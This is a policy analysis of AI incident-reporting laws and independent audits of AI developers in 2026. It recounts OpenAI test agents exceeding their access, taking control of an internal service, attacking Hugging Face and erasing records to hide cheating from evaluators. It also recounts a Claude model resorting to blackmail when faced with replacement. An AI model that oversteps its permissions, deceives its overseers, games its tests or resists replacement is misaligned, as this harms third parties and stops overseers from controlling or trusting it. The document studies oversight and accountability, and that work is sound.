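During an official investigation, OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. The public learned of this from the complaint in November. It is unclear how serious most of these cases were. The Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson described its work since the attack as "extensive and transparent" and said that it had engaged constructively with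 the office, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the allegation is true, even a prosecutor with subpoena power struggled to get a full list, and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, has weaker powers.

Developers had not usually reported their own failures. In an assessment from late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly published reports on misuse of their models, but these described what criminals and foreign governments had done, which is much less embarrassing for a developer than its own failures.

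### OpenAI noticed trouble weeks before the attack

Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Staff traced the activity to a test of hacking skills, and the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop.

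On 4 July the agents used an internal service so heavily that it crashed. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The incident response leaders had not realised that the agents were communicating with each other, or why this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

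A broader duty to report could have alerted an authority to these signs before the attack. The table shows when reports would have been due if the law had covered each event and the deadline had run from the day OpenAI noticed it. New York and Illinois will apply the 72-hour deadline from 2027, and California is considering 48 hours.

| What OpenAI noticed | Date | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours | Due within 48 hours |
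|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between agents and forbidden internet access | 26 May | 10 June | 29 May | 28 May |
| Suspicious activity in the research network | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 29 June |
| Agents in control of an internal service | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July | 7 July |

By 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began, only the first report would have been due under California's 15-day deadline, but all three would have been due under either of the shorter deadlines.

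Reports might not have prevented the attack. The staff who let the test continue in June might not have recognised it as something to report, and officials might have filed the report without reading it. Reporting would more plausibly have helped inside the company, because someone would have had to write down what the agents were doing and get a manager to approve the report. The leaders might then have connected the events of May and June before restarting the tests.

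### Was the attack a "critical safety incident"?

SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically, but only SB 53 was in force in July. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face attack. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as a death or an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and an incident must meet three requirements to qualify.

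| Requirement | Why the attack may meet it | Why it may not |
|---|---|---|
| The model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information | They may simply have used every means available, without hiding anything |
| This happened outside a test designed to provoke it | The test measured hacking skills on set tasks in a closed environment, and nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company | It was still a test of hacking, with safeguards switched off |
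| It demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a complex attack without human direction | There were no injuries and little financial damage, far from 50 casualties or $1 billion |

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the third requirement would be the hardest to meet. OpenAI's August report strengthened the case that the attack met the first. OpenAI found that the models involved had sometimes tried to erase or alter records of their work to hide their cheating from evaluators, and that their written reasoning was explicit about the deception. On the third requirement, a prosecutor could quote OpenAI's own description of the attack as the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. It is still uncertain whether the attack was reportable, but the case looks stronger than it did at first.

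OpenAI needed weeks of investigation to find this evidence. If the 15 days ran from 20 July, they ended on 4 August, three weeks before the report came out. Arnold and Llerena object to such laws because a developer must know how dangerous an event was before it can tell whether it must report it, even though incident reports are supposed to help people work that out.

No SB 53 filing about the attack has become public. OpenAI may have filed one confidentially, but it would have been due two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, so the public would not have learned of the attack any sooner. Arnold and Llerena note that existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary, so officials might not have learned much from a filing either.

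The EU Code requires signatories to give more detail, including the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the corrective actions and the root cause. They must also watch media reports and give users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. That would help when the victim knows about an attack before the developer does, as happened in July.

### What investigators found that system cards had not shown

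The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so no system card was due. Under SB 53, the confidential summary of risks from internal use is the document most likely to cover such a model.

In July Arnold and Llerena listed questions about the attack that outsiders could not yet answer. OpenAI's August report answered several of them.

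| Question in July | OpenAI's answer in August |
|---|---|
| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes, in May and June |
| How long did detection take? | The attack began on 11 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |
| Did the company's monitoring identify the problem? | It raised alerts, but staff let tests continue in June and restarted them in July |
| Did the set-up push the models towards this behaviour? | Some tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and earlier training had sometimes rewarded cheating |
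| How did the models differ from those in public use? | They lacked the usual safeguards; with ChatGPT's normal set-up, attacks on infrastructure in the same test can become over 100 times rarer |

OpenAI also let METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examine how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas OpenAI had stressed that they were looking for the answers.

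Hugging Face's records provided another check. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's own analysis supported OpenAI's statement that the models were trying to solve the test and had no malicious intent.

Outsiders know far more about this attack than they could learn from a typical system card. But that is because the victim kept good records and OpenAI chose to publish its findings and let investigators in. Arnold and Llerena warn that under voluntary reporting, companies that share information face more scrutiny than those that don't.

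### Which design choices decide what gets reported

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They describe a reporting system by seven choices:

- its purpose, which may be to learn from incidents or to hold someone accountable;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
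- which types of incident it covers;
- how far a danger must have developed before someone reports it;
- whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary;
- whether reporters are anonymous;
- what the recipient does with the reports.

The fourth choice explains most of what went unreported in 2026. Wei and Heim divide the path to harm into four stages, which OpenAI's case illustrates. A *hazard* is a flaw, such as a weakness in an internal service. It becomes a *situation* when something exposes the flaw, as when OpenAI gave capable agents access to that service. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, like the unauthorised internet access in May. A *harm event* is one that did, like the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 mostly covers harm events, and only if the harm is severe.

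A reporting rule limited to severe harm would miss most of the incidents from which developers could learn. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, about 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and 82% caused none. With a very low threshold, trivial reports can make the important ones harder to find, but for frontier AI that risk looks manageable at present. If OpenAI's count of 80 is typical, the largest developers would send officials a few hundred reports.

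The definition also has to be hard to evade. Wei and Heim describe Kesari's study of American laws that make companies report data breaches. Where states exempted encrypted data, companies did not report breaches in which thieves also took the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Kesari also found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Complaints measure companies' conduct only indirectly, but this is some of the closest evidence available on whether mandatory incident reports can change it.

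Who reports matters because no single party may know everything about an incident. In July OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over an internal service, and Hugging Face knew that an unknown agent had attacked it. An office that received reports from both could have suspected a link by 16 July, four days before the companies found the link themselves.

The most difficult choice in designing a reporting system is its purpose. Wei and Heim find that systems rarely achieve both learning and accountability, since people are reluctant to volunteer information to someone who can fine them. American aviation separates the two. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs a voluntary system that removes reporters' names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. When the railway regulator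 copied the model, only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would cooperate as much as airlines, because developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

California could require developers to report serious events, including loss of control that injures no one, and set up a separate, non-punitive channel for less serious near misses. The aviation and railway examples suggest that this channel would work only if developers helped design it and trusted whoever ran it.

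### California's plans to widen the definition

In response to the attacks, California Governor Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The recommendations, published in November, would expand incident reporting and cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations are not binding, and legislators could not introduce bills until they returned to Sacramento on 7 December.

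The wider definition matters more than the shorter deadline. With a 48-hour deadline but the current definition, OpenAI would still have had no clear duty to report any of the warning signs from May to July.

OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal to require monitoring for conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the takeover of OpenAI's internal service, the clearest warning before the attack, because that service didn't belong to a third party. The quoted proposal would require developers only to look for such conduct, so the state would need a separate rule to make them report what they found.

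## Does independent checking make reports more accurate?

Independent checking can make reports much more accurate, at least when the organisation under review doesn't control the checker. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors became 80% less likely to hide illegal pollution once factories could no longer choose or pay them and other engineers repeated some of their measurements. AI developers choose who reviews their reports and can keep much of the evidence out of what the reviewers publish, but outside reviewers have still found mistakes that ordinary readers could not have spotted.

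### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat's most polluting factories have had to send the state regulator a yearly report by an outside auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and a proper one cost up to about 40,000, so auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

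Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They took 473 factories and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
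- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

The other factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the researchers sent engineers to a sample of these factories too, without warning the auditors. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings fell just below it. The share of false reports was 23 percentage points lower under the new rules, at about 6%.

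Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the factories with the new rules. So the reform changed how individual auditors behaved, rather than only replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the factories under the new rules. If the readings followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a factory from 50th to about 42nd place out of 100, counting from the cleanest. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most. They faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, for the worst violations.

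The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each rule needed the others. A well-paid auditor could still take a bribe if nobody backchecked the readings. With backchecks alone, an auditor known to be lenient would still attract customers. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not have afforded to take the measurements. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped by itself, but a government that copied only one of these rules could not count on the same result.

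### Investors trust inspected auditors more

American companies still choose and pay the auditors of their accounts. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect those auditors. The new regime took effect at different times for different companies and auditors, and Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used those differences in a 2020 study to measure its effect. They found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings announcements once the regime applied, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible.

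This is encouraging for AI because it suggests that government inspections of auditors can help even if companies still hire the auditors. But the study shows only that investors trusted the accounts more. They might have reacted more strongly because the accounts had become more accurate, or because they assumed that inspected auditors did better work. In Gujarat, engineers measured the pollution again, but nobody in this study rechecked the companies' earnings.

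### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In one from February 2026, Anthropic argued that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the tests Anthropic used to assess this risk, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

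According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster AI research, and discussed the evidence with them in a shared chat channel. METR began the review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and published its findings in May.

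Anthropic wrote in its report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." Five of the 16 participants had at first given a less reassuring answer. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, adding that it had gone back to those five and that they had then changed their minds or explained that they meant something else. METR learned from private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which nobody could have discovered from the public documents.

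| METR's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | METR expected a correction and dropped the objection |
| The survey asked about "modest" improvements, but the report left that word out | METR expected a correction and dropped the objection |
| The most reassuring answer available was "less than 50%" | Objection stands |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Objection stands |
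| A model could greatly speed up AI research without replacing researchers entirely | Objection stands |
| Anthropic gave no argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Objection stands |

The third objection is the most serious for the survey. Fifteen people who each saw a 1% chance would have ticked the same box as fifteen who each saw a 45% chance, though those estimates have very different implications for safety.

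METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used it for months without any credible account of it automating a dangerous field of research. Based on the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Its review therefore lets readers judge separately whether the conclusion is right and whether the developer has shown that it is.

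The corrections METR expected were small and affected wording rather than evidence. But they made the report look better in the second version of METR's review, which listed no remaining problems with how Anthropic presented its information. METR (2026) therefore recommends reading the first version. METR published both versions and listed the differences, which is good practice.

METR saw only summaries of the conversations with the five employees, so it couldn't rule out strong pressure on them, though it had no reason to suspect it. The public saw much less than METR did, because Anthropic kept its internal tests and the details of its monitoring private. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but the terms of the pilot allowed it to veto publication.

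In a companion review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also judged whether Anthropic was right to black out five passages of another report, which covers the risk that Opus 4.6 might deliberately undermine people's work. METR read all five passages. It thought that publishing them would have some downside for the company without telling the public much more about the risk, although Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

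These revisions made the reports more accurate, but they don't show that Anthropic became more careful. METR also recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. If Anthropic did so because of the review, then the review changed its conduct.

### A disagreement about a threshold

By November METR was disputing a more important judgement in Anthropic's August report, which described the company's models as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A second opinion is especially useful here because of the pressure Karnofsky described to find that a model is below a threshold.

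The review was part of a longer investigation. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They interviewed employees and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

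Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 using Anthropic's index of test results, and said its estimate was higher because it included models the company had not yet released. The gap is well within the margin of error, so the card wasn't necessarily wrong. The card was based on older models, and outsiders could not know how the newer ones would change the estimate.

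Readers can check very little of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

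The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer. In Gujarat, though, a second engineer could check the first by repeating the reading. The closest equivalent for AI would be a second reviewer with the same access who reached a conclusion without seeing METR's.

### Four levels of assurance

A review based on a few documents deserves less confidence than one based on months inside a company, but a developer can describe both as independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make the difference clear. It defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information.

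| Level | What the auditor does | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly assesses a particular system | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | Sees more private information, trusts the company's statements less and looks at the company as a whole | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
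| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Level 1 was the best anyone in the industry was doing in January 2026. METR's reviews that spring seem to have been at level 1, since METR worked mostly from what Anthropic sent it. METR's work inside Anthropic later that year looks closer to level 2, though it examined only one kind of risk. An auditor working at either level could not be sure of detecting a developer that set out to deceive it.

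Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. This would matter in cases like METR's review of Anthropic's July models. METR published its verdict on 5 November, almost four months after the date the risk report covered.

### Who chooses the reviewer?

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match this. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for them. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that outsiders used to test mostly finished models shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development.

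The table compares these arrangements with the audit that Illinois will require.

| | Who selects | Who pays | Access | Who sees the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, but not according to the result | Unredacted material | State and public get a redacted copy |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, under Anthropic's plan for non-profits | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff, with exceptions | Public, with redactions |
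| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | More limited so far | More limited so far |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, data, records and staff | Public, with redactions |

AB 1405, a bill introduced in California's legislature in 2025, provides for a public register of AI auditors. A register can help a developer find an auditor and help the state keep track of bad ones, but it doesn't give anyone access to a model.

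The developer selects the reviewer in every row of the table. Even under Illinois's rule on fees, an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. Gujarat's old rules also looked strict, and they failed for much the same reason. A state with both an audit duty and a register could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that all large developers contribute to, and have a second auditor repeat some of the work.

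Anthropic's terms for METR are the most generous so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic has given up the right to veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, a right it still had over the reviews in the spring. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material.

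Other reviewers have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is examining the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture already has a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, but a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence among its requirements, including that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be independent of its management, could request an outside review. It had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

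OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets only what OpenAI thinks its project needs. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

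A more worrying term bars Apollo from publishing anything it learned in interviews with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Employees may also be nervous about talking. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

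### Trade secrets, security and too few reviewers

Developers object that reviewers could leak trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and hackers hired to test their defences. A developer could let a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on its premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This deals with leaks but not with what can be published, because information that rivals would want, such as how a company trains its models, may also be the best evidence of how risky those models are. If reviewers can say which conclusions depend on redacted evidence, as METR does, readers at least know which ones they must take on trust.

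The **security** objection is that attackers could target each additional person who has access to a model or its safeguards. Developers can respond by having reviewers work on site. METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware and offices, so the company can apply its own security rules to them. Public versions of the reviewers' findings can leave out details that would help an attacker, while directors and, where appropriate, regulators read the full text.

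The **shortage of qualified reviewers** is harder to solve. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that small organisations could work in consortia and automate routine checks. They also want auditors to need accreditation and to be supervised by a body like the one that inspects American financial auditors, because an industry growing this fast could easily end up with many bad auditors.

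Random checks would help reviewers with little time and regulators with few experts. If 10 of the 100 checkable claims in a developer's report are false, a team that examines 20 at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one false claim, assuming it recognises those it examines. In Gujarat, backchecks of 20% of the readings, combined with the other reforms, were enough to get most auditors to report honestly. But the reviewers have to pick the claims themselves, and the developer must not know in advance which ones will be checked.

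## Can reporting make developers less candid?

Reporting can give developers reasons to be less candid, because a frank report may harm a company more than a vague one. An outside reviewer can correct a false claim, but can't easily make up for a test that the developer avoided running or a promise that it never made. Such omissions make it harder for overseers to see what a developer is doing, even if the developer is as careful as before.

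Reporting could make developers less candid in four ways. The public may blame developers for what they admit. Lawyers may advise against specific promises that a court could enforce. Staff who have to argue that a model is safe may stop looking for signs that it isn't. Deadlines tied to product releases may leave too little time for an honest account. The table separates observed harms from those that are so far only theoretical.

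| Possible harm | In other industries | At AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Critics blame companies for what they disclose | Observed | Observed in two cases |
| Companies disclose less as a result | Reluctance observed, cause unclear | Argued |
| Legal duties make promises vaguer | Vaguer wording observed, cause unclear | One suggestive case |
| Safety cases discourage staff from looking for danger | Argued | Argued |
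| Release deadlines lead to rushed reports | No evidence here | Argued |
| Reports tied to releases miss internal models | Not applicable | Observed |

### Detailed reports attract accusations

In *Government Orchestration at Play*, Bartosch, Avetisyan and Thompson studied the EU's Non-Financial Reporting Directive, which made large companies report on their social and environmental conduct, using data on more than 1,500 companies worldwide from 2007 to 2018. Companies that had to report received significantly more public accusations of irresponsible conduct, according to Radboud University's *Sustainability reporting no longer shields companies from criticism*.

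While reporting was voluntary, a company could deflect criticism by publicising fairly generic good works. Once its competitors had to report too, campaigners and journalists could compare the companies. A company that gave more detail also raised expectations that critics then held it to.

The researchers consider this a success because the EU had left oversight to outsiders, who were now doing it. That is a fair reading, but managers who see that giving more detail attracts accusations still have a reason to give less the next year. The study measured accusations, not candour, so it doesn't show whether managers reacted this way. Managers also had little time to react before the data end, because the EU's rules applied from 2017.

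Accusations may cost companies less than managers fear. Engelen (2025) found in *Are Firms Penalized for Their Involvement in Human Rights Violations* that share prices did not react to accusations of human rights violations. Even so, companies seem to avoid the most embarrassing subjects. *Carrot or stick*, a study of social reporting in Southeast Asia, found that companies were reluctant to report on child labour, human rights and corruption.

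An AI developer can avoid an embarrassing result by not running the test, much as some heart surgeons avoided the sickest patients once states published death rates.

### How the press treated a frank system card

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and had access to emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The testers prompted it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals. When its only options were to accept replacement or attempt blackmail, it often threatened to reveal the affair. When it had more options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

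Most of this context was missing from headlines such as the BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025). The BBC's article did explain the restricted choice, and it quoted a safety researcher, Aengus Lynch, who wrote that blackmail occurred "across all frontier models". Semafor's *Anthropic's AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025) shows that a headline could be accurate and just as short.

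Anthropic had also included some damaging evidence from an outside group, Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. Apollo found that this version schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had encountered, and advised against releasing it even internally. Anthropic's executives told Axios that the final model was safe after further fixes.

*When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) reported a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company. Goldman thought other developers might disclose less to avoid the same treatment. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic, unlike some of its competitors, had published a full safety report at launch. A month later, Anthropic published a study in which other developers' models also resorted to blackmail, at rates of up to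 96% (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*). The headlines in May had therefore singled out the company that disclosed the problem, although its competitors' models had it too.

Some of the coverage was favourable. *The integrity behind ethical AI*, an editorial in The Christian Science Monitor, found Anthropic's openness as striking as the blackmail.

There is no sign that the backlash made Anthropic less candid. It published the wider study within weeks, and in September it corrected some wrong test figures in its *System Card* (2025) and listed the correction at the front. The backlash also can't explain Google's late report or OpenAI's missing one that spring, because both came before it. But if another developer quietly dropped an embarrassing test after seeing the headlines, outsiders would probably never know.

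### Critics objected to a practice that Anthropic disclosed

The second case concerns Anthropic's own conduct. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card. The card disclosed that Anthropic would silently give some users a less capable model when they asked for help developing advanced AI. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

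The next day Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that users would see every such downgrade. It kept the restriction itself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

This is unusually clear evidence that a system card can change what a developer does, because critics learned of the practice from the card and Anthropic changed it within a day. The change made Anthropic more transparent to its users, though not obviously more careful about catastrophic risk. Another developer might instead conclude that nobody would have complained if Anthropic had left the practice out of its card. Acting on that conclusion would be risky, because users might have worked out why their answers were worse, and a practice that outsiders uncover usually looks worse than one the company admits.

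Requiring every large developer to run the same tests would reduce the penalty for candour. If they all had to publish results from the same blackmail test, journalists could still write alarming headlines, but they would have less reason to single out one company.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

Suppose a developer's safety team wants to promise in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for six weeks. A company lawyer points out that if one test lasts only five weeks, California could fine the company for breaking its own framework. The lawyer suggests promising "sufficient time for external testing" instead. The company may still allow six weeks and be just as careful, but outsiders can no longer check whether it kept its promise.

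The best measurements of this kind of vagueness come from European climate reports. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which first applied to the 2024 financial year, requires companies to publish much more about their effects on the environment and society. Bax, Paterlini and Valentini (2026), in *Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity*, analysed reports from 2020 to 2024 by the companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of large companies in the eurozone. They used a language model to find each sentence that made a climate commitment and to judge whether the commitment was specific. They then calculated a *cheap talk index*:

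cheap talk index = vague commitments ÷ all commitments.

The median share of commitments that were vague rose from 0.550 before the directive to 0.592 afterwards, or about four more vague commitments per 100. A report picked at random from after the directive would be vaguer than one picked from before it about two times in three.

The same companies apparently became more open about climate risks, even as their commitments to address them became less precise. Before the directive, the typical report had about three sentences on climate opportunities for every two on climate risks. Afterwards, the numbers were about equal.

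Bax and colleagues had only one year of data after the change and no comparison group, so they can't show that the directive caused either trend. They suggest that legal caution or standard templates could explain the vaguer language. Any effect might be larger in California, because SB 53 lets the state fine a developer for breaking its promises as well as for failing to report.

Among frameworks written for SB 53, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework fits the argument best. Gallagher found it much thinner than the company's voluntary policy. But Anthropic soon loosened the voluntary policy too, citing competition, and one company's documents aren't enough to separate the effects of competition from those of legal risk.

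Researchers could apply the cheap talk index to safety frameworks by counting how many commitments name a test, a threshold or a deadline. They could compare versions from before the governor signed SB 53 with later ones. Zhu's archive of the frameworks would make this fairly easy.

Lawmakers could also make vague reporting a violation. If SB 53 required a statement of how long outside experts test each model, developers could no longer just write "sufficient time."

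Developers would still fear being sued for an honest answer. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem with AB 2013, a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books gives authors evidence for a lawsuit. If it leaves this out, the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, so breaking the disclosure law may be cheaper than complying.

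Safety reports create a similar conflict. If a developer admits that its monitoring has gaps, someone harmed by its model could quote the admission in court.

### Should developers argue that a model is safe?

A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, while a risk report collects evidence about how dangerous it might be. Ryan Greenblatt argues for risk reports in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He worries that researchers who have to write a safety case will spend their time looking for reasons the model is safe. He also thinks the company would very likely go ahead even if the researchers couldn't find good reasons, so they would be under pressure to make the safety case look as good as possible.

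Greenblatt's ideal risk report would cover incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and any risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Its writers wouldn't have to judge the overall level of risk. Outside experts with no financial interest in the company would review the report and say whether the redactions removed important evidence.

The main argument against this concerns the burden of proof. Suppose a developer has never tested whether its model can evade monitoring. In a safety case, that gap counts against the developer, because it can't support its claim that the monitoring works. But the same gap may look reassuring in a risk report, because nobody has found evidence of a problem. This difference matters a great deal because developers control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for more.

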